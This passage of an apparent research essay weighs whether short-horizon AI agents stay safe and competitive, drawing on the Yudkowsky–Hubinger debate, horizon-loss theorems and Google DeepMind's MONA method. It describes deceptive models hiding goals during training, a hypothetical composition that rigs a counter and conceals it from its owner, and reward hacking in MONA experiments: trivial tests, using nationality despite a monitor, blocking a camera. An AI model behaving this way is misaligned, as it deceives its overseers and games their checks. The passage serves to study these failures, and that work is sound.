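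Some plans may be impossible for people to check. Carlsmith mentions the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, that making the world safe from AI may require something as difficult as steerable nanotechnology. If nobody can tell a working design from a broken one, rewarding the design that looks best will not reliably produce one that works. Carlsmith takes this seriously but gives it less weight than Yudkowsky does. He thinks people are too quick to conclude that if humans cannot do a task themselves, only an AI with long-term goals could do it, and so overlook tasks that humans cannot do but can check.

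Drexler responds by insisting on proposals that people can understand. He calls poorly explained plans good candidates for rejection, though he is willing to let the process that produces a plan be much more obscure than the plan itself. Critics can make checking easier by pointing out flaws that a person may be able to confirm but would never have found. A small trial can also replace some of the prediction. If a plan remains unclear after all this, rejecting it avoids any harm it would have done, but it may have been a good plan, and a competitor with a far-sighted agent might carry it out. A system of services therefore loses the value of every good plan that its overseers, even with help, cannot recognize as good.

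## The case that compositions bring far-sighted optimization back

Suppose a set of bounded services builds a factory through thousands of short tasks, and it opens on a date chosen three years earlier despite strikes, late deliveries and bad soil. Something must have arranged those tasks to meet that date. Critics of bounded designs think that whatever arranged them is a far-sighted optimizer, even if no single service optimizes beyond the end of its own task.

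The clearest statement of this criticism comes from an online discussion in November 2021. In *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*, Evan Hubinger (2021) proposed an eight-step plan for making powerful AI safe with current machine learning methods. The first step is to describe a simple class of agents that can do everything people need from a powerful AI but never have a reason to be deceptive. A deceptive model here is one that behaves well during training for the sake of something it will do later. Hubinger's best guess was a myopic agent, which cares only about its next action. He expected this step to be one of the easiest, but Eliezer Yudkowsky compared it to belling the cat, a task that is easy to propose and very hard to carry out.

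### The work and the parts

Yudkowsky and Hubinger used the design of a system of molecular machines as their test case. Yudkowsky wanted an example of a "pivotal act", an act large enough to prevent someone else's AI from destroying the world, and Hubinger accepted this one for the sake of argument. The machines have to produce good effects over hours and days. Yudkowsky argued that the work done by the whole AI that designs them is far-sighted, and that it doesn't matter whether its parts are short-sighted, just as it doesn't matter that a computer's transistors contain no models of the future.

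A commenter called TekhneMakre read this as a kind of conservation law, and Yudkowsky endorsed the reading. Another commenter, TurnTrout, later supplied an argument for it. Put together, the case runs as follows:

1. The most important tasks have distant targets, and a useful plan has to hit its target reliably.
2. Obstacles vary, so a plan that succeeds reliably must lead to different actions when the obstacles differ.
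3. Whatever produces such a plan must therefore reason about distant effects.
4. If an assembly of short-sighted reasoners produces it, either some of them are not really short-sighted, or the assembly is a far-sighted reasoner that runs on them as a program runs on transistors.
5. By default, reasoning about distant effects aims at the wrong effects and requires a dangerous reasoner.
6. So an assembly that can do the most important tasks is dangerous by default.

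TurnTrout's argument covers the second and third premises. If one of two roads to a store may be closed, a plan that always reaches the store has to choose the road based on which one is closed. A pivotal act could meet a great many such obstacles. The passage that Yudkowsky endorsed contains the third and fourth premises. TekhneMakre states the fifth in a separate sentence, without an argument.

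The conservation claim, which is the third and fourth premises, seems right to me only if the far-sighted reasoning can come from the humans in the system. A printed recipe can lead to a cake three hours later, though the printer did no reasoning, because the cook who wrote the recipe did. Donald Hobson, another commenter, described a way to design molecular machines on the same principle. Human engineers with unlimited computing power would search every arrangement of 100 atoms in a one-nanometre box for the one that best transfers torque, search again for the smallest working logic gate, and then copy an existing microprocessor design with the tiny gates. The conservation claim holds here because the engineers do all the long-term planning. This approach helps only with tasks that humans can plan, and Yudkowsky thinks that no pivotal act is among them.

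### An imitator with no stake in the outcome

Hubinger agreed with the conservation claim but thought it did not apply to his proposal, which was for a single model rather than an assembly. The model's one objective is to produce the output that HCH, an ideal tree of people who answer one another's questions, would produce. The tree is only part of the objective's description, so the model contains no tree and can search, predict and plan in whatever way gets it closest to the right output.

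Suppose someone earns money by predicting a chess grandmaster's next move. To do this well, the predictor has to understand why the grandmaster gives up a piece for an attack that will arrive fifteen moves later. But the predictor is paid today for a correct prediction and loses nothing if the attack fails. Hubinger's model would likewise understand distant consequences without having a stake in them.

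Yudkowsky asked why such a model would not try to get more computing power to improve its imitation. Hubinger answered that its objective scores the action, not the state of the world that follows. He cited a proof by Alex Turner that the usual tendency to acquire resources disappears when an objective is defined over actions and observations instead of world states. He added that this is not quite enough, since the model might, for example, create other agents that are not myopic.

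The commenter dxu, trying to argue as Yudkowsky would, objected that a model that closely imitates a far-sighted process will also reproduce whatever deception the process would engage in. An imitation loose enough to lose the deception will probably lose the useful planning too, since both come from reasoning about how to get results. Hubinger replied that the solution is to imitate something that would not deceive anyone, such as HCH.

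This reply makes the proposal depend on HCH, and Hubinger himself suspected that HCH is not capable enough for a pivotal act. He suggested a stronger objective, in which the model outputs the hypothesis that maximizes HCH's prior belief in it multiplied by how well it fits the data. This seemed to dxu like adding gears to a perpetual motion machine, which makes the impossible step harder to find but does not remove it. Yudkowsky worried that real imitations of people would be imperfect and would kill everyone if scaled up to do vast amounts of work. Hubinger agreed that this is a fair objection to simply training a model to imitate people and then amplifying it.

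Some of the safeguards may also reduce capability. Hubinger pointed to a decision rule called LCDT, under which an agent assumes its choices cannot affect other agents, to show that a safe imitator is possible in principle. Joe Collman objected that a simulation of HCH has to contain agents, or something that counts as agents. A model that follows LCDT would assume that changing one part of its simulation could not affect the simulated people in the rest, and so would reason badly about all of them. Collman thought LCDT removes the dangerous incentives, but expected it to be "too broken to do anything useful".

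### Five senses of myopia

By this point Hubinger and his critics were using the word "myopic" for different things. TekhneMakre separated five of them, and applied them to a model that learns to imitate HCH or a particular person:

| Sense | The agent is myopic if | Is the imitator myopic? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Training never directly rewards it for giving up reward now to get more in later episodes | Yes |
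| Objective | Its score can be computed without understanding distant consequences | No |
| Behavior | Its outputs do not successfully target distant consequences | No, if it is competitive |
| Thought | It does not use an understanding of distant consequences in its reasoning | By default, no |
| Values | It does not pursue particular distant consequences | By default, no |

TekhneMakre then claims that an agent with a far-sighted objective or behavior will by default have far-sighted thought, that such thought leads by default to far-sighted values, and that an agent with far-sighted values will almost certainly be deceptive.

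An agent can easily be myopic in training without having a myopic objective. Carlsmith notes that AI companies train chatbots on single conversations, yet want them to refuse to help with a bomb even if it will not go off for ten years. Someone therefore has to think a decade ahead to decide what counts as a good answer in a single conversation.

TurnTrout argues for the step from behavior to thought, and Hubinger accepts the conclusion, saying that any competitive myopic agent would have to fully understand how to do long-term reasoning. But for his purposes, an agent is myopic if it has no reason to deceive, so he calls TurnTrout's point "orthogonal to myopia".

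Most of the disagreement is about the step from thought to values. TekhneMakre concedes that the case for this step may still need to be made, and later offers two considerations in its favor. The first is that reasoning about how to bring about results is already close to scheming in the space of possible algorithms. The second is that training would push a model away from scheming only as far as needed to get good answers on the training examples. Richard Ngo raised a similar doubt in the same discussion. He thinks a model trained to imitate HCH would more naturally pick up HCH's long-term goals than the goal of imitating HCH, because it has to do long-term planning anyway.

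Hubinger grants much of this. He agrees that far-sighted values are the default, and that training on "imitate HCH" alone would most likely produce a model with some other goal that happens to produce similar behavior. The later steps of his plan are supposed to prevent that by checking early in training that the model belongs to the safe class and then keeping it there. He considers the checking the hardest part. For the first step, he claims only that a far-sighted thinker without far-sighted values is possible and not too complicated to describe.

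Yudkowsky offered an analogy relevant to the same step in a September 2021 conversation with Ngo about whether an AI could be very good at science without being good at taking over the world. He said that a system good at driving red cars will be nearly ready to drive blue ones, even if it has never driven one. Ngo thought that the ability to reason about affecting the world comes in degrees, and that the training data could determine how much of it a system acquires. Yudkowsky also recalled a language model that was trained with an attention window of about 380 tokens (roughly, words) and then worked with about 4,000, so a limit during training may not hold in use.

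The driving analogy makes it plausible that an AI able to plan one thing could plan another. But a person who can drive a blue car may not want to, and Yudkowsky himself says that the shared skill does not mean the AI has ever driven one. An attention window limits what the model can use without limiting what it aims for. So the argument that far-sighted thought leads to far-sighted values rests mainly on intuitions about what training tends to produce, and people's intuitions about this differ.

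No one in the exchange argues for the last step, from far-sighted values to deception, but there is a familiar argument for it. A model that has goals for the period after training can protect them by hiding them. Whether it does so also depends on whether it understands its situation and expects the deception to work.

### What long-range competence proves

There is now a mathematical result close to the third premise. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that receives a goal with up to n sub-goals, which it has to achieve in order. The environment is finite, every state is reachable from every other, and the agent can see the state it is in. Suppose that for every such goal the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. Then anyone who can watch its choices can work out the probability P of any transition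 in the environment, with an error of at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

An agent that can do longer tasks has a more accurate model of the world contained in its choices. For example, for a transition with P = 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the maximum error falls from about 0.24 when n is 11 to about 0.07 when n is 101.

The proof uses the agent's choices to infer how likely an event is. For example, a lever might work with some unknown probability. The agent can succeed either by pressing button A now and having the lever work at most k times in the next 100 pulls, or by pressing button B and having it work more than k times. A competent agent presses the button for the more likely outcome. If it switches from B to A when k reaches 70, the lever works about 70% of the time.

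Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and cannot see the whole state. An agent therefore cannot avoid needing a model by randomizing.

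A second theorem in the 2025 paper covers agents whose goals must come true immediately after their first action. Even if such an agent is optimal, its choices give no useful bound on any transition probability, so an agent with only one-step tasks can do without a world model. Hubinger's imitator also has a one-step task, but it still needs a world model because to find the correct output it has to work out what HCH would conclude about the distant future.

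These theorems support the conservation claim but not the fifth premise. They apply to any system that turns goals into actions, so a whole composition can count as the agent, and the knowledge may be spread across its parts or held by a person within it. They establish that the knowledge exists, but not that the system uses it to plan. They also assume that the goals come from outside the system. An agent that pursued its own aim regardless of what it was asked to do would not meet their conditions, but one that hid such an aim and did as it was told would.

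### One line of shell script

The short-horizon AI in Carlsmith's billion-dollar example works toward a distant result only to get reward now. If he is right that this avoids the usual dangers of a long-term goal, the conclusion about danger does not follow even if the conservation claim is true.

Yudkowsky's answer to this was originally about a planner that only outputs plans. He said it was "one line of outer shell command away from being a Big Scary Thing". Carlsmith agrees that people could fairly easily turn a powerful short-horizon agent into a dangerous long-term optimizer. But the wrong command can make many things dangerous, including an AI with perfectly good goals. He thinks a system that people can misuse is a different problem from one that already has dangerous goals.

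In the post *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), the model, rather than a human, writes the command. The post describes a text-prediction model that has no memory or wants and can produce about ten seconds' worth of coherent thought at a time. A user asks it for a way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model replies with a short script that prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code.

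In the story the user does not run the script, but the post describes what might happen if they did. The script might crash, or place a pile of unwanted orders. Or one call to the model might detect that the pieces are badly coordinated and write a program to coordinate them. Other calls improve that program, a branch starts to record results in a database, and the best-organized branch shuts down the rest. The result is a ruthless paperclip optimizer, although the model never had a motive to create one and wrote the script because it was a good answer.

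The first part of the story is close to current practice, since developers routinely run language models in loops that execute the models' own code. The later part is speculative, and each stage depends on the code working well enough to reach the next. In the discussion under the post, one critic complained that it presents an intuition as an argument. The critic also read the post as claiming that agency is independent of optimization power, and thought this plainly false.

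I think the story makes a narrower claim plausible, that an answer can contain an agent even when the system that gave the answer is not one. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* reports a similar view, that the danger lies in how hard it is to search for powerful plans, though people look for it in the AI that makes decisions. If so, examining the motives of each service will not be enough, because a service with harmless motives can produce a dangerous plan. Carlsmith's reply still applies if someone examines the plan before running it and can tell what it will do. In the story, not running the script is enough to stay safe.

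### Reasoning, steering and having goals

Participants in this debate often move between three conclusions that need different evidence. The first is that a system reasons about the future. The second is that it steers the future, meaning that it brings about a particular distant result across many different circumstances. The third is that it has its own goals for the future, which it would pursue without being asked or rewarded. A weather forecaster only reasons about the future. In the workshop from earlier sections, the planning service reasons ten episodes ahead and the whole arrangement steers toward 135 units, but only the owner has that goal.

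Steering can do a lot of harm even if no part of the system has a distant goal. Suppose the owner gets tired of choosing between plans and has a service do it, by picking the plan with the highest forecast total on the counter. The planners get their reward today if their plan wins, and the other services get theirs for completing today's step. Assume that if the owner notices a rigged counter after three episodes of production, the owner can repair it at no cost:

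| Plan | Forecast total on the counter |
|---|---|
| Build the tool | 135 |
| Rig the counter openly; the owner repairs it after three episodes | 120 |
| Rig the counter and hide it from the owner | 180 |

The choosing service picks the hidden fraud, and the owner gets 90 real units. Each service optimizes only for its own episode, yet the composition commits and conceals the same fraud as a single agent with a ten-episode horizon, because the rule for choosing plans introduces far-sighted optimization. This is the strongest part of Yudkowsky's argument, and it doesn't depend on the step from far-sighted thought to far-sighted values.

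The composition would still respond differently from a far-sighted agent if the owner replaced the rule. An agent with its own goal of a high count would have a reason to resist, but no service would have a reason of its own to do so, because none would lose anything by the change. The next round of plans would serve the new rule. But a plan already under way might include steps to keep the owner from changing the rule, if those steps raised the plan's forecast, and the services would carry them out despite having no interest in the outcome.

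## How much reward a short horizon gives up

In the invented ten-episode workshop, a short horizon gave up 35 of the 135 units that the best plan would have made, or 26%. Small changes to the example can move that loss almost anywhere between 0% and 100%, so it is weak evidence for the claim, made by critics of bounded agents, that a short horizon sacrifices a lot of useful reward.

### Longer workshops and more tools

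Suppose the workshop runs for N episodes. An agent that always produces makes 10N units, and one that builds the tool first makes 15(N − 1). The two plans tie at N = 3, with 30 units each. In a shorter workshop the tool isn't worth building, so the one-episode optimizer loses nothing. In a longer one, it loses a share of

[15(N − 1) − 10N] / [15(N − 1)] = (N − 3) / [3(N − 1)].

This loss is 11% at N = 4 and 33% at N = 100, and it approaches one third as N grows. More generally, if one investment multiplies output by c, the limit is 1 − 1/c.

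Now suppose the agent can build any number of tools, each of which raises output by 50%. After k episodes of building, the total is 10 × 1.5^k × (N − k) units. The best plan is to build until three episodes are left, which yields 30 × 1.5^(N−3) units. That is about 513 units in ten episodes and nearly 30,000 in twenty, while the one-episode optimizer makes 100 and 200. It gives up about 80% of the possible output over ten episodes and more than 99% over twenty, and this share approaches 100% as N grows.

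The loss can approach 100% even without compounding. If each tool adds a flat 5 units, the best plan spends almost half its episodes building, and after 100 episodes the one-episode optimizer has earned 92% less than that plan. So the loss depends mostly on whether the agent keeps having new opportunities to invest. An agent has few of these when it answers customers' questions one at a time and many when it runs a company.

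### Looking a few episodes further

The owner might try to recover some of this by letting the agent look M episodes ahead. If the reward is still the number on the counter, the agent compares these totals at the start:

| Episodes ahead (M) | Produce | Build the tool | Rig the counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| 4 | 40 | 45 | 60 |
| 10 | 100 | 135 | 180 |

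Rigging earns more reward than producing when the horizon M is at least 3 episodes, and building earns more than producing when M is at least 4. Rigging also earns more than building at every horizon above one episode, so the owner can't get the agent to build the tool instead of rigging just by changing the horizon.

This would change if the fraud took longer to set up than the tool. If setting it up took three episodes, the fraud would record 20(M − 3) units and would not overtake building the tool until M = 10. An agent that looked four to eight episodes ahead would build the tool.

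*MONA* describes a small simulated world with a safe range of horizons. The agent earns a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can cheat by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both boxes into the hole. Longer horizons made cheating more likely. When the approval guiding the agent was noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but some horizons still gave strong performance without cheating. To choose such a horizon in real work, developers would have to know roughly how long the quickest way to cheat takes.

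A longer horizon can also reduce the reward, even without fraud. In an example from the appendix to *MONA*, an agent makes one choice and then follows either an upper or a lower path to the end. A one-step optimizer takes the upper path and earns a total of 91, while a two-step optimizer takes the lower path and earns −91. This would happen if the rewards were 1, −10 and 100 on the upper path and −1, 10 and −100 on the lower one. The one-step optimizer would compare 1 with −1 and take the upper path, while the two-step optimizer would compare −9 with 9 and take the lower. A three-step optimizer would take the upper path.

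The one-step optimizer did well by luck, and *MONA* still treats it as a good rule of thumb that agents with longer horizons are more capable. But only perfect optimization over the whole task guarantees the highest reward. At shorter horizons, reward can rise or fall as the horizon grows, so testing one short horizon and one long one reveals little about those in between.

### What the worst case allows

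For discounting, there is a standard bound on the loss. Let G be the discount rate that reflects what the owner wants, and g the smaller one that the agent plans with. If every reward lies between 0 and Rmax and the agent knows exactly how its environment works, it loses at most

(G − g)Rmax / [(1 − G)(1 − g)].

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) give a short proof of this bound in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. A reward of Rmax at every step is worth Rmax/(1 − G) under the owner's discount rate and Rmax/(1 − g) under the agent's, and the bound is the difference between these two sums. Switching from G to g never raises a plan's value and lowers it by at most this difference, so the plan that looks best to the agent falls short of the truly best plan by at most the same amount.

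With G = 0.99, g = 0.9 and Rmax = 1, the two sums are 100 and 10, so the agent may lose as much as 90 out of a possible 100. Even with g = 0.98, it may lose as much as 50.

Some environments come fairly close to this worst case. Suppose an agent can have 0.08 per step from now on, or nothing for 25 steps and then 1 per step forever. At g = 0.9 these are worth 0.80 and 0.72, so the agent takes the 0.08 per step. At G = 0.99 they are worth 8 and about 78, so the owner loses about 70. But if actions affect only the immediate reward, the owner loses nothing at any discount rate. The loss therefore depends on the environment, and the worst case is a poor guide to any particular task. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, by Jiang, Singh and Tewari, identifies properties of the environment that limit the loss. Some depend only on the rewards, and others only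 on how actions change the agent's situation.

If rewards can be negative, the loss can be far larger. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nidadala and Guthi, 2026) gives an example in which each greedy action earns 1 and each patient action earns 0, but even one greedy action leads to a penalty just beyond the horizon. An agent might earn 10 from ten greedy actions and then lose 1,000, while an agent that is always patient ends with 0. The penalty can be any size, so there is no limit to how much worse the greedy agent can do.

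In other tasks, looking further ahead eventually stops helping. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) defines the "effective planning horizon" as the look-ahead beyond which more information about the future adds no profit. A scheduler whose planning window moves forward over time needs to look no further than this, but an episodic agent's window shrinks as the episode runs out. If its reward were each day's profit, it would sell all its remaining charge before midnight, even if it knew prices would be higher in the morning. Longer episodes make this waste less frequent but do not eliminate it.

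### When the agent's model is wrong

The bound assumes that the agent predicts its environment perfectly. Jiang and colleagues found that when an agent has learned its model from limited data, a shorter horizon can do better because it reduces overfitting. An agent that searches many policies for the best one will probably find one that looks good only because of errors in the model, and a shorter horizon leaves fewer policies to search.

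If the rewards are fixed but the environment can vary, we can count the policies that would be optimal in at least one environment. When the discount rate is 0, future rewards count for nothing, so the only such policy is the one that always takes the highest immediate reward (assuming no ties). The set of these policies never shrinks as the discount rate rises. With 10 states and 2 actions, it can include at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies when the rate is close to 1.

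The agent's loss then has two parts. One is the bound above, which shrinks as g approaches G. The other comes from errors in the model, and it grows with g but shrinks with more data. Their sum is generally lowest at an intermediate discount rate.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random environments with a true discount rate of 0.99. The planner learned each environment from between 5 and 50 records of random behavior, each ten steps long. On average, the best discount rate for planning was well below 0.99 at every amount of data, and it rose with more data. They found the same pattern in a planner that had an accurate simulator but could simulate only a limited number of futures. Searching to an intermediate depth always earned the most reward, and the best depth increased as the number of simulated futures rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

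*HaM-World* (2026) shows a similar effect in a planner that learns a model of its environment and normally looks six steps ahead. The planner's best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks tested. At 20 steps, its return on three of the tasks was between 8.8% and 85.8% lower than at six, and planning took more than three times as long.

None of this does much to answer the competitiveness objection to bounded agents, which is mainly about very capable AI. As an agent's predictions improve, its best horizon gets longer and the advantage of a short one disappears. A far-sighted agent can also plan only a few steps ahead when it judges its model unreliable, but an episodic agent has no reason to look past the end of its episode even when its predictions are good.

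### Games that need little planning

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, studied how much planning common test environments require. They completely mapped 155 of these, including Atari games and small mazes, and then tested a simple rule, which picks the action with the highest average total reward if every later action were random. Following this rule was optimal in 104 of the 155 environments. PPO, a popular training algorithm, learned to play 95 of them optimally, and the rule was also optimal in 80 of those.

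Where the rule fails, looking ahead carefully for a few steps before playing randomly is often enough. The "effective horizon" is roughly the number of steps this takes, adjusted for the number of random trials. In most of the environments, the effective horizon was much shorter than the game.

The original environments were all deterministic. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) added a 25% chance at each step that the game would repeat the previous action. The simple rule still achieved at least 95% of the best return in more than half of the games, and many others needed only two to five steps of look-ahead.

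The simple rule has a short search but a long optimization horizon, because it counts reward all the way to the end of the game. These results therefore don't show that short horizons usually give up little reward. In the workshop, suppose the agent can't rig the counter and picks at random between producing and building until it has the tool. Building first leads to 135 units, compared with an average of about 125 for producing first. The rule therefore builds the tool, which the one-episode optimizer never does.

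Laidlaw and colleagues make the same distinction with a task in which all the rewards arrive at the end. Its effective horizon is short, but an agent that ignored later rewards would have nothing to guide it. The effective planning window, an older measure of how many steps ahead an agent has to consider rewards, is therefore the full length of the task. The benchmark results support the view that an agent can be very competent within an episode without elaborate planning, but they do not establish that the episode can be short.

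*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of steps over which errors accumulate, but still counts rewards far in the future. Park and colleagues trained simulated robots on as many as a billion recorded steps, and none of four standard methods could solve all four of their hardest tasks. Such methods often estimate the value of one step from an estimate of the next, so errors build up over a long task. Using fewer of these estimates gave much better results, for example by adding up the actual rewards over many steps before relying on an estimate.

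One test task is a lock with a long combination. The agent receives −1 at every step until it reaches the goal, and a wrong action sends it back to the start. An agent that maximized only its next reward would have no reason to choose the right action over a wrong one until it was one step from the goal.

### Programming one attempt at a time

For some useful tasks, the immediate reward is enough. *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, 2025) looked at language models that write a program, see the result of some tests and try again. Whether a program is correct doesn't depend on the failed attempts before it, so the model only has to write the best program it can on each turn.

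In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models this way. They collected unfinished programming attempts, had the model write only the next program, and rewarded it for the share of hidden tests that this program passed. Later turns did not affect the reward. On a standard set of programming problems, this raised the success rates of two small models by 9.0 and 6.2 percentage points. The results at least matched those of two methods that trained on whole sequences of attempts. The models also kept improving for up to eight turns, although no training example had more than three. This is good evidence that training on one step at a time need not reduce performance, at least for small models and self-contained problems.

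Jain and colleagues attribute the success to the task being "one-step recoverable", which roughly means that an agent that makes one mistake and then plays perfectly loses no more reward than the most it can earn in a single step. This condition does not ensure success by itself, because the workshop without the rigging option also meets it. Producing for one episode before building the tool reduces the total by only 5 units, and an episode can yield 15. But the one-episode optimizer makes this mistake seven times before the tool stops being worth building, and so loses all 35 units.

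The programming models avoid this loss because a program's immediate reward already ranks it correctly against the alternatives. Immediate reward is less reliable in a large software project, where code that passes today's tests can make next month's changes harder.

### Longer runs by current agents

*Infrathon* (2026) tests language-model agents on long engineering tasks in which they improve the software that trains and runs AI systems. One experiment with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 compared three ways to use the same amount of computing time: one long run of 12 or 24 hours, two independent runs of half that length, or four of a quarter. Each set of shorter runs was scored by its best result.

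Astra did better with one long run on all six tasks, while Claude did better with short runs on three of them. The experiment changed how long the agents could work but not their training, so it measures the loss from restarting from scratch more directly than the loss from a short-sighted objective. The latter may often be small. Among the benchmark's main runs that had made some progress in the first half of the available time, the second half improved the typical score by only about 2.5% for either model. Even so, in four of the twelve comparisons, the short runs were ahead when their time ran out, but the long run later overtook them.

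## Whether an overseer can supply the missing foresight

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *MONA* introduces Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, a training method that combines one-step optimization with approval rewards. If overseers can supply enough foresight through these rewards, a short horizon need not reduce an agent's capability much, even in tasks with many opportunities to give up reward now for more later.

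### What the method changes

At each step, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent learns to choose the action *a* that maximizes

r(s,a) + the expected total of all later rewards,

where *s* is the current situation and r(s,a) is the immediate reward. Under MONA, the agent learns to maximize

r(s,a) + A(s,a),

where A(s,a) is the overseer's approval. Ordinary training can use approval too. But it also credits each action with the rewards and approvals of later steps, and MONA does not.

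Developers can convert an existing training program fairly easily. They record the agent's runs, cut them into one-step episodes, add the approval to each step's reward, and apply the usual training algorithm. Producing the approval is harder. *MONA* suggests several sources, including a hand-written rule, a model of human ratings, and an AI judge. Because training can happen offline, an overseer could carry out a whole research project before judging one action. The agent may also explain its action before the overseer judges it, although this gives it more opportunity to persuade the overseer when it is wrong.

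The safety argument includes a theorem about control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could get more reward by controlling that thing directly. To find these incentives, researchers draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, then look for a path from the agent's action, through that thing, to a reward the agent is maximizing. Under ordinary training, an action affects the next situation, which affects the one after it, and so on to the last reward, so the agent has an incentive to control every later situation. Under MONA, the agent maximizes only the current reward and approval, and no path through a later situation leads back to either, so the agent has no incentive to control what happens later.

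The agent still has an incentive to control the approval, for example by misleading the overseer about the action under review. This is single-step reward hacking, and MONA does not prevent it. Developers can limit it by keeping each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. The theorem also describes only the training objective. A model might already have goals of its own, or it might learn a multi-step trick because the first step happens to earn immediate reward.

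### What good approval guarantees

Suppose the approval for an action, A(s,a), equals the total reward an optimal agent would collect from the next step onward. Then r(s,a) + A(s,a) is the highest total reward possible when starting with that action. An agent that maximizes this sum at every step therefore follows an optimal policy, so with perfect approval, optimizing one step at a time does not reduce total reward.

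The theorem takes the reward as given. In the hypothetical workshop, an overseer who perfectly predicted the counter's reading instead of real output would value rigging the counter at 180 units and building the tool at 135, so the agent would rig the counter. The overseer therefore has to forecast what the owner wants, even if no one can measure it well enough to use it as a reward.

*MONA* has a second theorem for imperfect overseers. If approval equals the total reward that a particular expert would collect by taking over after the agent's action, the agent does at least as well as the expert. If the agent chooses only the first action and the expert chooses the rest, the total reward cannot be lower than if the expert had chosen every action, because the agent could have picked the expert's own first action. The same argument applies when the agent also chooses the second action, then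 the third, and so on to the end.

An agent can even outperform its expert by a lot. Take an expert who always produces and so makes 100 units in ten episodes. This expert would never build a tool but would use one if it were there, making 15 units in each of the nine remaining episodes. If approval measures real output, the agent compares these values at the start:

- Produce: 10 + 90 = 100
- Build the tool: 0 + 135 = 135
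- Rig the counter: 0 + 90 = 90

It builds the tool and makes 35 more units than the expert. An agent that merely imitated the expert would have made 100.

But suppose the tool takes two episodes to build and is useless when half finished. The best plan makes 8 × 15 = 120 units. The expert would abandon the half-built tool and go back to producing, so starting on it is worth only 90 units, compared with 100 for producing, and the agent never starts. With this kind of approval, the agent finds improvements that help when the expert takes over after one step, but it can miss those that need two unfamiliar steps in a row. A similar problem makes AlphaGo's Move 37 hard to reach with approval.

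The overseer's forecasts only need to be accurate enough to rank the actions correctly. In the earlier example, the agent can spend an episode building a tool or earn 10 units by producing. If the overseer adds a bonus equal to the tool's predicted value, and no bonus for other actions, the agent builds the tool whenever the prediction is above 10. The tool's true value is 45, from 5 extra units in each of nine episodes, so the overseer can underestimate it by three quarters and the agent will still make the right decision. Overestimates can also do harm, since a prediction of 11 for a useless gadget would make the agent waste an episode building it.

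### Tests on two language tasks and a gridworld

In the first experiment in *MONA*, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash had to write ten test cases for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A second model rewarded tests that were valid and correct, but did not check whether they covered the whole problem. The program's reward depended mainly on how many of those tests it passed. The agent could therefore cheat by writing tests that were correct but trivial.

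The researchers trained some agents in the ordinary way and others with MONA, giving both the same rewards. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agents were cheating heavily. For a problem about sorting a list, one wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, the MONA agents earned less of the reward used in training but did much better on high-quality tests that neither kind saw in training.

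So the short horizon improved performance here on the measure that matters. But the comparison favours MONA, because the ordinary agents were learning from an outcome they could corrupt. An agent that learned from the high-quality tests might well have beaten both kinds of agent. The task also required very little foresight, since the judge only had to recognize a correct test. And the researchers had told the model that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions, because it was otherwise too good at such problems for training to improve it.

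In the second experiment, the agent rewrote invented loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to accept each one using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the rewritten version. In the data, nationality always matched the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow matched it only 70% of the time. With +1 for a correct decision and −1 for an incorrect one, an agent that used only cash flow could average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinarily trained agents scored higher than that because they used nationality despite the monitor. The MONA agents scored about as well as they could without using nationality, and the reward they gave up was reward that the developers did not want them to earn.

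The third environment was the small gridworld in which an agent can block a camera with one box and then score twice. The researchers computed the approval from a policy that pushes in a single box, as intended, and added random noise to imitate a worse overseer. The one-step agent did the task properly when the approval was perfect, but less consistently when it was noisier.

The size of the rewards probably explains part of this. The agent receives a reward of 1 for finishing the task and −0.01 for each step, so a step toward the goal is worth only about 0.02 more than a step away from it. A small error in approval can easily reverse which of these steps ranks higher, but would hardly affect a choice between finishing the task and abandoning it. An agent with a longer horizon can count the reward for finishing directly and depend less on the overseer.

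Without any approval from an overseer, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but it cheated less than an agent with very noisy approval. Bad advice from an overseer can therefore be less safe than no advice.

Two further tests help explain why the method works. The first started with an agent that always blocked the camera. MONA removed the habit in about as many training steps as it took to teach the task from scratch, so the method can correct an agent that already uses the trick as well as keep one from discovering it. In the second, blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one, and agents could have longer horizons without cheating.

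The researchers also report an inconclusive experiment in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training to teach the agents to collude by taking turns winning at a very low price. The agents tried various forms of collusion but always went back to competitive bidding, as they did under MONA. Ordinary training therefore produced no lasting collusion for MONA to prevent.

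### From predictions to outcomes

The more an overseer relies on real outcomes instead of forecasts, the more the method resembles ordinary training. *MONA* sets out six ways to produce approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

| How the overseer arrives at the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
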